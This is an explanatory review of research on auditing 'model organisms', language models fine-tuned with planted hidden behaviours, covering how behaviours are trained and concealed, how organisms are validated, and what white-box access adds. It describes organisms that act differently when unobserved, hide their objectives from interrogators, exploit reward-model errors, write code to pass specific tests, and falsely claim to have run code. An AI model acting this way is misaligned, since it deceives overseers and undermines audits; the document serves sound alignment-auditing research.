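# White-box auditing of fine-tuned model organisms: what it can establish beyond behavioural evaluation

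## What a model organism is and how its behaviour and internals can be examined

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour, often a concealed one, so they can study it or test methods for finding it. The name comes from biology. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, compared the work to mouse studies, in which scientists recreate a disease in the laboratory to understand it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research agenda Anthropic published in August 2023, gives as the main reason for building model organisms that a model that is very good at deception will also evade the methods meant to detect it, so researchers should start with models they have made deceptive themselves.

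Most organisms begin as a finished chat model, called the organism's base model, though elsewhere that term often means a model with no chat training. Researchers add the planted behaviour by fine-tuning the base model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) splits such a behaviour into a trigger, the context that brings it out, and a reaction. One of the paper's organisms mentions submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. Other triggers are as narrow as one sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Some behaviours, such as flattery, hardly need a trigger.

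Researchers plant a behaviour in a model organism so that they can check an audit's findings against a known answer. An auditor who reports a secret loyalty in a commercial model, or who finds nothing, may have no way to learn whether that result is right. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 organisms covering 14 different behaviours. An AI agent investigates each organism and submits ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The results across many organisms give a success rate, which researchers can use to compare sets of tools.

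Scoring auditors also requires models without the planted behaviour, since an auditor who flagged every model would score perfectly on organisms alone. The base model can serve as a control, but it lacks the side effects of fine-tuning. A better control goes through similar training with the behaviour left out. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five pairs of organisms and controls this way. Each organism misbehaves in one way, for instance by leaving an obvious danger out of its advice, only when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews the responses. Its control was trained on the same kinds of question and system prompt, always with a well-behaved answer. The match is imperfect because each organism had about 7,200 training examples and each control about 3,600.

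### Built directly, or emerging from training

In *Three types of model organism*, Ward calls a model organism "constructed" only if its makers optimised directly for the property they wanted to study. To produce a "natural" organism, researchers alter an ordinary training process in some plausible way and observe what develops. The standard example is emergent misalignment, which Turner, Soligo and colleagues study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning on a narrowly harmful dataset can make a model misaligned across many unrelated subjects, although nobody wrote this broad misalignment into the training data. Surveyed experts had not expected this result.

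Ward adds a "worst-case" type, built to be as difficult as possible for a safety technique to handle, and places AuditBench in it. Commenters on the post doubted that this differs much from "constructed", since both involve direct optimisation. For an audit, the difference between constructed and natural organisms matters more, because it affects how well the makers know the correct answer. The makers of a constructed organism know what they tried to plant, though they still have to check that the training worked. With a natural organism, they have to discover the property by testing, so their answer may be incomplete. The answer for a constructed organism can be incomplete too, because fine-tuning can have unintended side effects, and an auditor who correctly reports one gets no credit for it.

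Natural organisms provide more information about how likely a failure is. The 2023 agenda arranges demonstrations along a spectrum, from behaviour that a model shows only after explicit training to behaviour that appears even when developers train against it. Most organisms made for auditing are near the explicit-training end.

### How researchers train an organism

The most direct way to make a model organism is to fine-tune a model on example conversations in which the assistant already shows the behaviour. This method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), adjusts the model so that each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example reply becomes more probable given the text before it. For each AuditBench behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Anthropic's Claude play an assistant with that behaviour and collected 3,000 such conversations. They mixed in 3,000 ordinary conversations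 to keep the organism's behaviour otherwise normal.

A behaviour can be planted by training a model on synthetic documents that describe it. The AuditBench team generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. After training on these, the organism shows the behaviour when a system prompt identifies it as PRISM-4. Szablewski and colleagues used news articles, advertisements and résumés for the same purpose, and one of their organisms learned eight false facts about baking cakes.

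Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual method, raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate. To plant a preference for Italian food, Szablewski and colleagues rewrote part of the preference data that a model's original developers had used, then repeated that stage of training. This more closely resembles how a quirk might enter a real model than fine-tuning a finished model does.

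Low-rank adapters (LoRA) store the changes made by training compactly, and all of these routes can use them. The base model's weight matrix W₀ stays frozen while training learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that W = W₀ + BA, up to a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, the rank AuditBench uses, the adapter holds about 524,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly. Multiplying BA by a number q between 0 and 1 gives a model between the base model and the fully fine-tuned one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) do this in *How to train your model organism*, giving up some of the planted behaviour to reduce damage to the rest of the model.

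Many organisms then need further training not to confess, because they admit to the behaviour when asked. For AuditBench, an automated pipeline generated prompts that drew out confessions, and a language model rewrote the replies to remove anything that revealed the behaviour. The team trained some organisms on the rewritten replies with SFT. It trained others with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples, using the original confessions as the bad ones. The choice of training method affects how easily an audit succeeds.

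### What there is to examine inside a model

A model's weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular text. The difference matters for behaviours with a trigger, because whatever makes the model respond to the trigger is always in the weights but may leave little or no trace in the activations when the text lacks the trigger.

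Many white-box methods work on one group of activations, the residual stream. For each token, the model keeps a vector x, a list of often thousands of numbers, which each layer updates in two steps. First, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens and adds its output to the vector, turning x into x + attention(x) if we leave out some normalisation steps. Then a second block, the MLP, processes each token separately and adds its own output in the same way. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, credits the idea in its course notes to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

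Every block adds its output to the stream, so vectors from the same point in two related models are easy to compare. Wang and colleagues subtract the base model's middle-layer vector from the organism's for the same text, and average the difference over the opening tokens of 10,000 web passages. An auditor can also add a vector to the stream, which is called steering, and see how the replies change.

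Gradients measure how much a chosen quantity, such as the logit of one word, would change in response to a small change in each weight or activation. Training uses them to reduce the model's errors. An auditor can use them to estimate which parts of a prompt a reply depended on, or to search for inputs that make a given reply more likely.

The methods an auditor can use depend on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels, following *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see part of the internals, such as logits and some activations, and fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets them read and change activations,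 compute gradients, and fine-tune the model towards any objective.

Other papers divide black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count a model's written reasoning as black-box evidence, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it under grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it in a separate "outside-the-box" category. The separate category makes more sense for model organisms, because anyone who can read the fine-tuning data can usually tell what the model was trained to do. A white-box audit of an organism therefore means one that uses weights, activations or gradients, usually alongside outputs. Behavioural evaluation uses only inputs and outputs, though it includes some techniques that aren't available in an ordinary chat window,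 such as prefilling, where the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply.

### Two models that 1,000 prompts cannot tell apart

Behavioural evidence has the advantage that the auditor has seen the system produce it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues, partly for this reason, that every audit needs at least black-box access. However, the system may behave differently on prompts that nobody tried.

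Model A and Model B are hypothetical models patterned on the pairs from Kane and colleagues. Model A always warns users about obvious dangers. Model B does the same unless the system prompt includes a statement that interactions reach the user unfiltered. An evaluator gives both models the same 1,000 prompts, none of which contains that statement, and gets identical answers. No score or statistical test based on those answers can distinguish the two models, however strict the grading.

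A larger sample helps only if it might contain the trigger. If an evaluator draws m prompts at random from a pool in which a fraction ε contain the trigger, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this formula to derive a series of lower bounds on an evaluator's error. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, 1,000 prompts have a 9.5% chance of including it, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 prompts. 1,000 clean answers therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only triggers that occur in more than about 0.3% of the pool. This assumes that the model misbehaves every time a prompt contains the trigger. If it does so half the time, the evaluator needs twice as many prompts.

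Srivastava also shows that an evaluator who chooses each prompt based on earlier answers has at most an mε chance of hitting a trigger placed at random among the possible inputs. Real triggers are usually less arbitrary, and an auditor who wondered whether model B behaves differently without oversight might find its trigger in a few minutes. The bound describes the worst case and is not an estimate of how well skilled auditors do.

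Kane and colleagues tested their pairs with ten kinds of attack. Five planted text at the start of the model's reply, and five recast the model as a character other than the assistant. In 100 completions per attack from each model, the organisms and their controls showed the hidden behaviour at indistinguishable rates. The trigger would presumably have separated them, but the test assumes the auditor does not know it.

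A and B answer some input differently, so their weights must differ. An auditor with the weights therefore has the relevant information in some form, but still has to extract it. Srivastava calculates how many samples a white-box evaluator would need to estimate the risk, but assumes that the evaluator already has a probe, a detector that uses the model's internals to recognise the triggered state better than chance. The evaluator may also draw samples from real deployment. When the behaviour is unknown, most of the difficulty lies in obtaining such a probe.

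### Five claims an audit might make

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as checking a specified claim against evidence, with a defined scope and criteria. Audits of model organisms involve at least five claims, which are easy to confuse but each need different evidence.

Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights or activations with those of its base model can establish that something differs, but this is true of any fine-tuned model. The comparison becomes informative when it reveals a difference that a similarly trained control model lacks.

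To claim that *the planted behaviour is X*, the auditor has to name the behaviour, and somebody has to decide how close the answer must be. For model B, they would have to decide whether "it leaves out safety warnings" is correct if the auditor never found the trigger. AuditBench accepts a match from any of ten guesses, while Szablewski and colleagues grade some hypotheses for relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. An auditor can also find the right answer by prompting alone, so a correct answer is not by itself evidence that access to internals helped.

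A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction in the residual stream. To claim that a feature represents X, the auditor needs to show that it tracks X on texts that weren't used to find it, and that it does not merely track something that tends to accompany X. For example, a direction that becomes active when model B reads "unfiltered" might represent the absence of oversight, but it might equally represent the word itself, in which case a question about unfiltered coffee would activate it too.

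Only an intervention can show that a feature causes X, because a feature can represent X without causing it if no later part of the model uses that feature. The auditor could suppress the feature's direction and see whether model B's warnings return despite the trigger, or add the direction and see whether the warnings disappear without the trigger. The auditor would also need to compare the results with those for other directions, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model.

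The claim that no such behaviour is present rests on a search that found nothing, so its strength depends on how good the search was. The auditor has to say which behaviours and contexts the search covered, and how often the same procedure misses behaviours of that kind in organisms known to have them. Kane and colleagues propose a detection method that fine-tunes a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how readily the model learns it. They state that they have not established the method's false-negative or false-positive rates, so a negative result cannot yet support a claim of absence. One commenter on Ward's post said that model organisms can demonstrate that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one doesn't.

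## Checking an organism's behaviour before the audit

If an auditor fails to find a planted behaviour, the method may be poor, or the training may have failed to instil the behaviour. A correct answer can also mislead, because fine-tuning sometimes damages a model in ways that reveal the behaviour, and a tool that detects this damage may be useless on a model that acquired the same behaviour in ordinary training. The audit's result alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the organism's makers have to test it first. They need evidence that it shows the planted behaviour when it should, does not show it when it shouldn't, and otherwise works like its base model. Papers usually call this step validation, but they also use that word for much else, so behavioural qualification is a clearer name.

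Training often fails to produce the intended behaviour. Wang and colleagues used plain DPO to train twelve organisms to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and only one passed their tests. Organisms trained with gentle settings wrote fluent replies but had not learned the bias, while those trained with stronger settings repeated a single token or stopped after a few words. An auditor who reported no age bias in one of the fluent models would have been right, but a grader using the answer key would have counted the report as a miss.

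### Measuring the behaviour with and without the trigger

The basic measure is the expression rate, the share of responses to trigger prompts that show the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues define it as

r(M) = E[1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)}], with x drawn from D_trig.

Here D_trig is the set of prompts that contain the trigger, and Y(x) is the set of replies to prompt x that count as the behaviour. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the organism M gives such a reply and 0 if it does not, so r is just the average over the trigger prompts. A second rate, r_c, uses the same formula on prompts that lack the trigger:

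r_c(M) = E[1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)}], with x drawn from D_cff.

D_cff is a counterfactual set, which ideally matches the trigger prompts in everything except the trigger.

Suppose a team wants an organism that chooses aggressive treatment when the patient is young. It writes 50 multiple-choice cases with a young patient, then copies each case with an older patient. The first organism it tests picks the most aggressive option in 38 of the young cases (r = 0.76) and 36 of the older ones (r_c = 0.72). This organism overtreats patients of both ages, and age makes almost no difference. A second organism also has r = 0.76 but picks the most aggressive option in only 12 of the older cases (r_c = 0.24). Only the second organism has the planted behaviour, although r is the same for both.

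An auditor who reported that the first organism overtreats patients would be correct, but the answer key would read "overtreats young patients". A white-box tool that searched the activations for a link between age and treatment might find nothing, and the researchers would blame the tool.

Milder versions of this occur in real organisms. After Wang and colleagues improved their DPO recipe, another twelve age-bias organisms averaged r = 0.63, above the required minimum of 0.60. But their average r_c was 0.34, above the permitted maximum of 0.30, and only two of the twelve passed both tests.

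A limit of 0.30 may seem lax for a behaviour that is supposed to depend on a trigger. The reason is that the aggressive option is sometimes the right one, so the base model (Llama 3.1 8B) picks it fairly often without any special training. The limits for each bias therefore depend on how often the base model already gives the biased answer:

| Planted bias | Base model's rate with / without trigger | Required r | Permitted r_c | Organisms that passed |
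|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young patient → aggressive treatment | 30% / 23% | at least 60% | at most 30% | 43 of 279 |
| Asian patient → low dose | 26% / 24% | at least 60% | at most 30% | 61 of 162 |
| Woman → rheumatoid arthritis | 4% / 2% | at least 75% | at most 5% | 59 of 162 |

Overall, 163 of 603 candidates passed, or 27%. Each test set had only 50 questions. If an organism gives the biased answer to 30 of 50 questions, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 46% to 72%. When a team tests hundreds of candidates and keeps those above a threshold, some will have passed by luck, and their rates would fall on fresh questions. A team could check this by retesting the chosen organisms on a second set of questions.

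### Two rules for accepting an organism

Kane and colleagues took organisms from AuditBench to test their detection method on models that others had built. They preregistered a filter with two criteria. An organism had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of responses, and the lower confidence bound on the difference between its rate and that of its base model, Qwen3-14B, had to be more than 20 percentage points. Seven of 13 organisms passed, including one that invents citations and one that writes code to pass specific test cases.

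The second condition rejects organisms with weak behaviour and also those from which researchers have sampled too few responses. Suppose an organism shows a behaviour 55% of the time and the base model shows it 30% of the time. With 100 responses from each, the 95% interval for the 25-point difference extends down to about 12 points, and the organism fails. With 1,000 responses from each, the interval extends down to about 21 points, and the organism passes.

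If a method fails on some organism, its inventors could decide afterwards that the organism was badly made and discard the result. Preregistering the filter's criteria prevents this. The filter still limits what the results cover. A method that works on these seven organisms may do worse on organisms that show their behaviour less often, and an auditor would need more help with those.

Szablewski and colleagues wanted to know whether the training method affects how easily white-box tools find a behaviour. A behaviour that an organism shows more often may be easier to find for that reason alone, so they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until organisms with the same planted behaviour had similar expression rates. A minimum rate would not have been enough, since organisms at 55% and 95% could both pass. On a separate test set, all but a few organisms had rates within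 6 percentage points of a reference organism's. The exceptions were OLMo models that had learned false baking facts from synthetic documents; their rates were slightly lower.

The team then tested for leakage, where the planted behaviour appears without the trigger in the prompt. The leakage rate averaged 0.14% across the trained organisms, with a maximum of 1.0%. Models with no planted behaviour scored 0.02%, which the team attributed to flaws in the prompt set and errors by the language model that judged the responses. Leakage was much higher, up to 12.5%, when the team gave a normal model written instructions to show the behaviour instead of training it.

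These leakage figures come from general prompts, so they are weaker evidence than r_c on closely matched prompts. An organism that is supposed to mention submarines in military conversations might also mention them whenever it is asked about ships. Few general prompts concern ships, so its leakage would stay low even though its trigger was broader than intended. Pairs of military and civilian questions about ships would reveal the broader trigger.

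Finally, Szablewski and colleagues gave samples of each organism's ordinary output to a language model that did not know the planted behaviour and asked it to guess. It scored near zero for most organisms but moderately well for the OLMo organisms that had learned about submarines from synthetic documents. The team excluded those organisms and their Gemma counterparts from its main results. Because the guessing model could not choose its own prompts, a low score shows only that the behaviour is not obvious from unrelated conversations, and a determined questioner might still find it.

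All of these rates also depend on the judge. Szablewski and colleagues calibrated their judge against a set of reference responses. Kane and colleagues used a judge to score how much of a task their "lazy" organism left undone. The judge sometimes gave scores above the maximum in its instructions, so they recalculated the scores from its counts of requested and completed items.

### Checks for damage from training

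An organism can pass every test of its planted behaviour and still be a broken model. Wang and colleagues propose comparing it with its base model in four further ways:

- **Knowledge.** They measure accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on questions from the organism's own field if it has one.
- **Chat quality.** A language model grades the organism's replies to the 80 questions of MT-Bench.
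- **Reasoning text.** Both models solve school mathematics problems step by step. A judge sees a few labelled examples from each, then guesses which model wrote each new solution. The team uses only problems that both models get right, so the judge cannot rely on mistakes. Accuracy of 50% means that the judge cannot tell them apart.
- **Activation differences.** A method called Patchscopes turns the average difference between the two models on web text into 20 candidate words for each of five token positions. A judge counts how many relate to the planted behaviour. If many do, an auditor could read off the answer without any conversation about the relevant subject.

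The team converts each result to a score, where 1 means the organism matches its base model. For reasoning text, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1, where d is the judge's accuracy. An accuracy of 75% gives a score of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to two released suites. The first was Pando, whose organisms recommend or reject cars according to a hidden rule and were trained to answer only "yes" or "no". The second was the suite of Szablewski and colleagues. A selection of the results shows how differently organisms can suffer:

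| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Judge's accuracy on reasoning text | Relevant words in activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (base) | 57.6% | 7.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Pando, as released, simplest rules | 56.2% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 1.6% |
| Pando, retrained with DPO, simplest rules | 56.8% | 7.1 | 53.0% | 0.5% |
| Pando, web text mixed into training, simplest rule | 56.8% | 4.7 | 98.0% | 1.1% |
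| OLMo 2 1B (base) | 38.6% | 5.3 | 50% | 0% |
| False baking facts, DPO | 39.2% | 5.3 | 48.2% | 0.1% |
| False baking facts, example and unrelated conversations | 37.2% | 3.9 | 57.7% | 0% |
| False baking facts, synthetic documents | 38.6% | 5.2 | 49.8% | 22.5% |

Knowledge scores barely change in any row, so a team that tested only MMLU would see almost no damage. The baking organism trained on synthetic documents chats and reasons much like its base model, but its activation difference yields words such as "Cooking" and "recipe". The one trained on conversations has the opposite problem. Szablewski and colleagues matched expression rates within this family and checked for basic coherence, and every directly trained organism passed the check. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that, of two baking organisms with expression rates of about 71%, one answered ordinary questions normally and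 the other repeated itself.

Mixing unrelated data into the training set is a common way to make activation differences less readable, but it can make an organism's reasoning text easier to recognise. Adding chat data did this in all six comparisons on the clinical organisms, whose activation differences were already almost unreadable. The organisms had picked up the style of the added data. With one dataset, 11.1% of their solutions to mathematics problems used bullet-point lists, compared with 1.5% of the base model's.

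Scaling down the adapter, the merging method that Wang and colleagues recommend, worked better. For one age-bias organism, it raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the base model's level. The planted bias was still as frequent at 80% adapter strength as at full strength, and it dropped below the required rate only at 60% or less.

Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier papers on model organisms and found that all of them reported how often the planted behaviour appeared. But only four explicitly reported a test of general knowledge, and none reported a full test of chat ability.

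Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note on AuditBench and two other groups of organisms, gives more evidence of damage. No organism in its sample stayed close to its base model on the whole set of tests, though most did well on MMLU. Most also became less consistent in their preferences between outcomes. An AuditBench organism trained to defer to users produced properly formed reasoning 56% of the time, compared with 100% for its base model. In other cases, it began with meaningless tokens or left out the markers that separate reasoning from the reply.

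The most serious finding for auditing is that some AuditBench organisms trained on synthetic documents about the fictional model PRISM-4 describe their planted behaviour in response to unrelated prompts. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions without the system prompt that identifies the model as PRISM-4. Of these, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the planted behaviour as if it were a documented fact. Multiplying these figures gives an estimated 3% of all completions that revealed the behaviour when the prompt had nothing to do with it. An auditor who read 100 completions could expect to find about three of these, without any skill or access to internals.

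Commenters disputed parts of the note. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the team had trained the Qwen organisms without reasoning, in a format that had no place for it, which probably explains the broken reasoning. The main AuditBench results came from Llama organisms. Another commenter argued that predicting web text is a poor test for chat models, and that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow instructions less exactly.

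These objections weaken the claim that the organisms are generally broken, but they do not explain the leaked documents. A third commenter, from a small independent team, reported similar leaks in many public organisms outside AuditBench. The reply about Qwen only partly addresses the concern, because other researchers use those versions. The seven organisms that passed Kane and colleagues' filter were all Qwen models, though they were trained on example conversations rather than the PRISM-4 documents.

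Ordinary training might leave readable activation differences, although Wang and colleagues assume that a realistic organism resembles its base model on unrelated text. If it does, excluding every organism with such differences would remove the cases in which comparing the two models should succeed. It is safer to report the score and keep the organism, unless the trace clearly comes from how it was built.

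### From behaviour to an objective

The planted behaviours discussed so far have been habits, such as mentioning submarines. Some audits concern an objective, which could produce many different behaviours, so no single expression rate can establish that a model has one. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) defines a model as having an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones it did not encounter in training. The definition does not require the model to represent the objective internally.

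A reward model is trained to imitate human judgements of a chatbot's replies, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. Because it only imitates those judgements, it can make systematic errors that a chatbot could learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues set out to build an organism from Claude 3.5 Haiku that does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. They call this behaviour reward-model sycophancy.

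The team began by inventing 52 errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, however unsuitable, and lower scores to replies that tell people to see a doctor. They trained the model on synthetic documents that presented the errors as real findings from a study at Oxford. They then used SFT and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the errors, and removed SFT examples in which any of the other five could have applied. One of the 47 was that reward models heavily penalise any admission that their errors affect a chatbot's behaviour, which gave the organism a reason to hide its objective.

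The held-out test used ordinary chat requests. For each of the five remaining errors, another model counted the replies in which the error could apply and how many of those exploited it. The exploitation rate is the second number divided by the first. After training on the documents alone, the rates were similar to those of the original model. They rose substantially during the later training, although that training had never rewarded these five behaviours. Two other splits of the errors into 47 and five gave similar results.

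A second test introduced errors that appeared in none of the documents. The organism received several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour a particular feature, such as unnecessary blocks of code. It then answered a question about a different article. Marks and colleagues measured how often the answer followed the reported preference, and subtracted the rate for articles about the preferences of four other groups, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers. The difference was near zero for the original model and for the model trained only on documents, and grew during the later training.

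These results rule out several simpler explanations. The organism did not just learn 47 separate habits, since it also exploited errors it had not practised. Exposure to the documents was not enough by itself, because the rates did not rise at that stage. The later training was not enough either, because the organism showed the sycophantic behaviours much less often when the team kept that training but skipped the documents. Nor was the organism just following any preference mentioned in the prompt, since that would have raised the rates for mathematicians and reviewers equally.

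One remaining alternative explanation is that the organism copies what it reads about AI systems. One of the synthetic documents reports that AI coding tools already use the variable names that reward models supposedly prefer. An organism that had learned to act like the AI systems in such documents would also exploit the held-out errors, and it would have nothing to copy if the team skipped the documents. The news test is some evidence against this explanation, because the article in the published example describes what reward models prefer, not what chatbots do. But an organism that adopted any preference attributed to an AI system might still pass, and comparisons with human mathematicians and reviewers cannot rule that out. A better comparison would use articles about the preferences of another kind of AI that plays no part in training chatbots.

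An open replication gives some evidence that the held-out test is hard to pass. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, holding out five of 51 errors and using 100 prompts for each error tested. A version trained with DPO exploited the held-out errors more often than before, but a version trained only with SFT did not. A team that had tested only the errors used in training could have accepted an organism that had only a collection of habits, and told auditors to look for an objective.

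Researchers who train an organism to conceal an objective must also check that it does so and that the objective is still there to find. Before their audit, Marks and colleagues confirmed that the organism could list all 52 errors when asked directly about the Oxford study. Sheshadri and colleagues ran an automated interrogator 100 times against each stage of their replication. It obtained confessions easily until the final stage, which trained the organism against disclosure. Confessions then fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator had been told about the errors or could write the start of the organism's replies.

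The two organisms still differ in how easily prompting reveals the secret. When Marks and colleagues asked their model to continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% of samples revealed something about the reward-model errors. The same approach almost never worked on the replication. Researchers who use a copy of a published organism therefore need to check the copy's own behaviour.

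### What the tests leave open

Two organisms can give the same answers for different reasons. Wang and colleagues trained their clinical organisms only on final answers, not explanations, and all 163 that they accepted had passed the limits for their bias. When the organisms gave a biased answer after reasoning step by step, the written reasoning used the patient's race in 79% of cases for the race bias, but the patient's age in only 9% for the age bias. The expression rates do not show this difference. The written reasoning is also output, and it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. To learn which mechanism an organism uses, researchers have to examine its internals and intervene on them.

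The rates also apply only to prompts like those in the test. Szablewski and colleagues took their trigger prompts from the same collection as the training data, although they kept the test prompts separate. Wang and colleagues generated training cases by showing a language model examples from the pool that supplied their test questions. In both studies, the organism may behave differently when a user raises the subject in an unfamiliar way.

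Even models that nobody has tampered with can have undetected behaviours. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes produces false claims of having run code that it cannot run. Kane and colleagues did not observe this with their own test prompts, and only a large automated search by another team had found prompts that elicit it. An organism built on such a model could inherit this behaviour, and its answer key would not list it.

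Good scores also do not make an organism realistic. Arcadia Alignment separates the question of whether an organism behaves like a model that a company might release from whether its planted behaviour could arise in a plausible training process. Tests of knowledge, chat quality and reasoning address only the first question. A model trained on thousands of examples of one odd habit could match its base model on all of these tests, even though no company would train a model that way. Wang and colleagues describe their criteria as proxies for realism, and both teams warn that optimising for such scores may raise them without producing better organisms.

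## Measuring what access to internals adds

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for looking inside a model in 2024, when outside auditors of leading commercial models could mostly only send prompts and read replies. They argued that a language model accepts too many inputs to test them all, so evaluators must guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. And when a model explains its own answer, the explanation often doesn't match how it reached that answer.

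Auditors with access to a model's internals can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures. They can also alter activations directly, which can expose a failure even when nobody has found the prompt that triggers it, or fine-tune the model to see whether a harmful ability returns after its developers tried to train it away.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of access to internals with a model that might adjust its answers to flatter a user's politics. An auditor who can only prompt the model can only check its answers for flattery. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model treats both alike. This evidence would be hard to get in practice, because a capable model probably represents whatever the user has just written, and a classifier that fails may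 just be weak.

The paper shows that white-box access lets auditors run more kinds of test, but it does not measure how much more they find. Its clearest examples of white-box attacks outperforming black-box ones come from image models, and it acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later that year, does not settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access. Researchers can measure the difference with model organisms by giving auditors different levels of access to the same organism and checking their answers.

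### When a few prompts would have been enough

Suppose an auditor runs a white-box tool on the submarine organism, sees "submarine" among the words the tool produces, and correctly reports the planted behaviour. If the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model five questions about military history, access to internals added nothing except perhaps speed.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder, where researchers credit a white-box tool with information that prompting would have revealed. The concern is practical. The team's post *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods* says that many existing organisms reveal the answer when prompted, and in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had their highest success rates with black-box tools.

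The way to measure what a tool adds is to run the audit twice, with and without the tool, and count only the difference. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this, scoring each tool by how much it improves an AI agent's predictions over those of an agent without it. The score therefore depends on what the agent without the tool is allowed to do.

### A limit on the gain

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add. It applies to an auditor who must predict an organism's yes-or-no answer to a new input, using these quantities:

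- D is the transcript, meaning the prompts already sent and the organism's replies.
- V is any explanation the auditor has obtained by asking the organism.
- W is the output of the white-box tool.
- X is the new input, and Y is the organism's answer to it, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Acc\*(D, V) is the highest accuracy that any method of prediction could achieve from the transcript, the explanation and the new input. Acc\*(D, V, W) is the highest accuracy when the tool's output is available as well. Then

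0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the organism's answer, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. The unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has about 0.69 nats of uncertainty. If the tool supplies 0.01 nats, the gain is at most √0.005 ≈ 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. If it only repeats what the auditor could have worked out from the transcript and explanation, both the information and the possible gain are zero.

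The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always chooses the more probable answer. Its expected accuracy on any input is therefore ½ plus the distance between the probability of "yes" and ½. The tool's output changes that probability, and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality then limits the size of that change according to how much information the output supplies.

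The actual gain in accuracy may be close to this limit or far below it. If the auditor starts with a 50% probability of "yes" and the tool moves it to either 57% or 43%, the tool provides about 0.0098 nats of information and raises accuracy by 7 percentage points, which is close to the limit. If the auditor instead starts at 90% and the tool moves the probability to 95% or 85%, each half the time, it provides more information, about 0.0145 nats, but accuracy does not change because the best guess is "yes" in either case.

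The limit applies to an ideal auditor who draws every possible conclusion from the transcript. A real auditor misses things, so a tool could help by highlighting a pattern in the transcript, without supplying any new information. Experiments with real auditors therefore measure the combined effect of new information and better use of the transcript.

### Organisms that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

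Zhong and colleagues built 720 organisms from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and controlled how much each would reveal when asked. Each organism answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each input gives ten facts, called fields. For a car, five fields have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as price.

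The planted behaviour is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the ten fields. With a tree of depth 1, the answer might be yes for any car from 2010 or earlier. A deeper tree might then split on the interior, with different price limits for leather and cloth. The team trained each organism on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different phrasings and kept it only if it answered more than 95% of unseen cases correctly.

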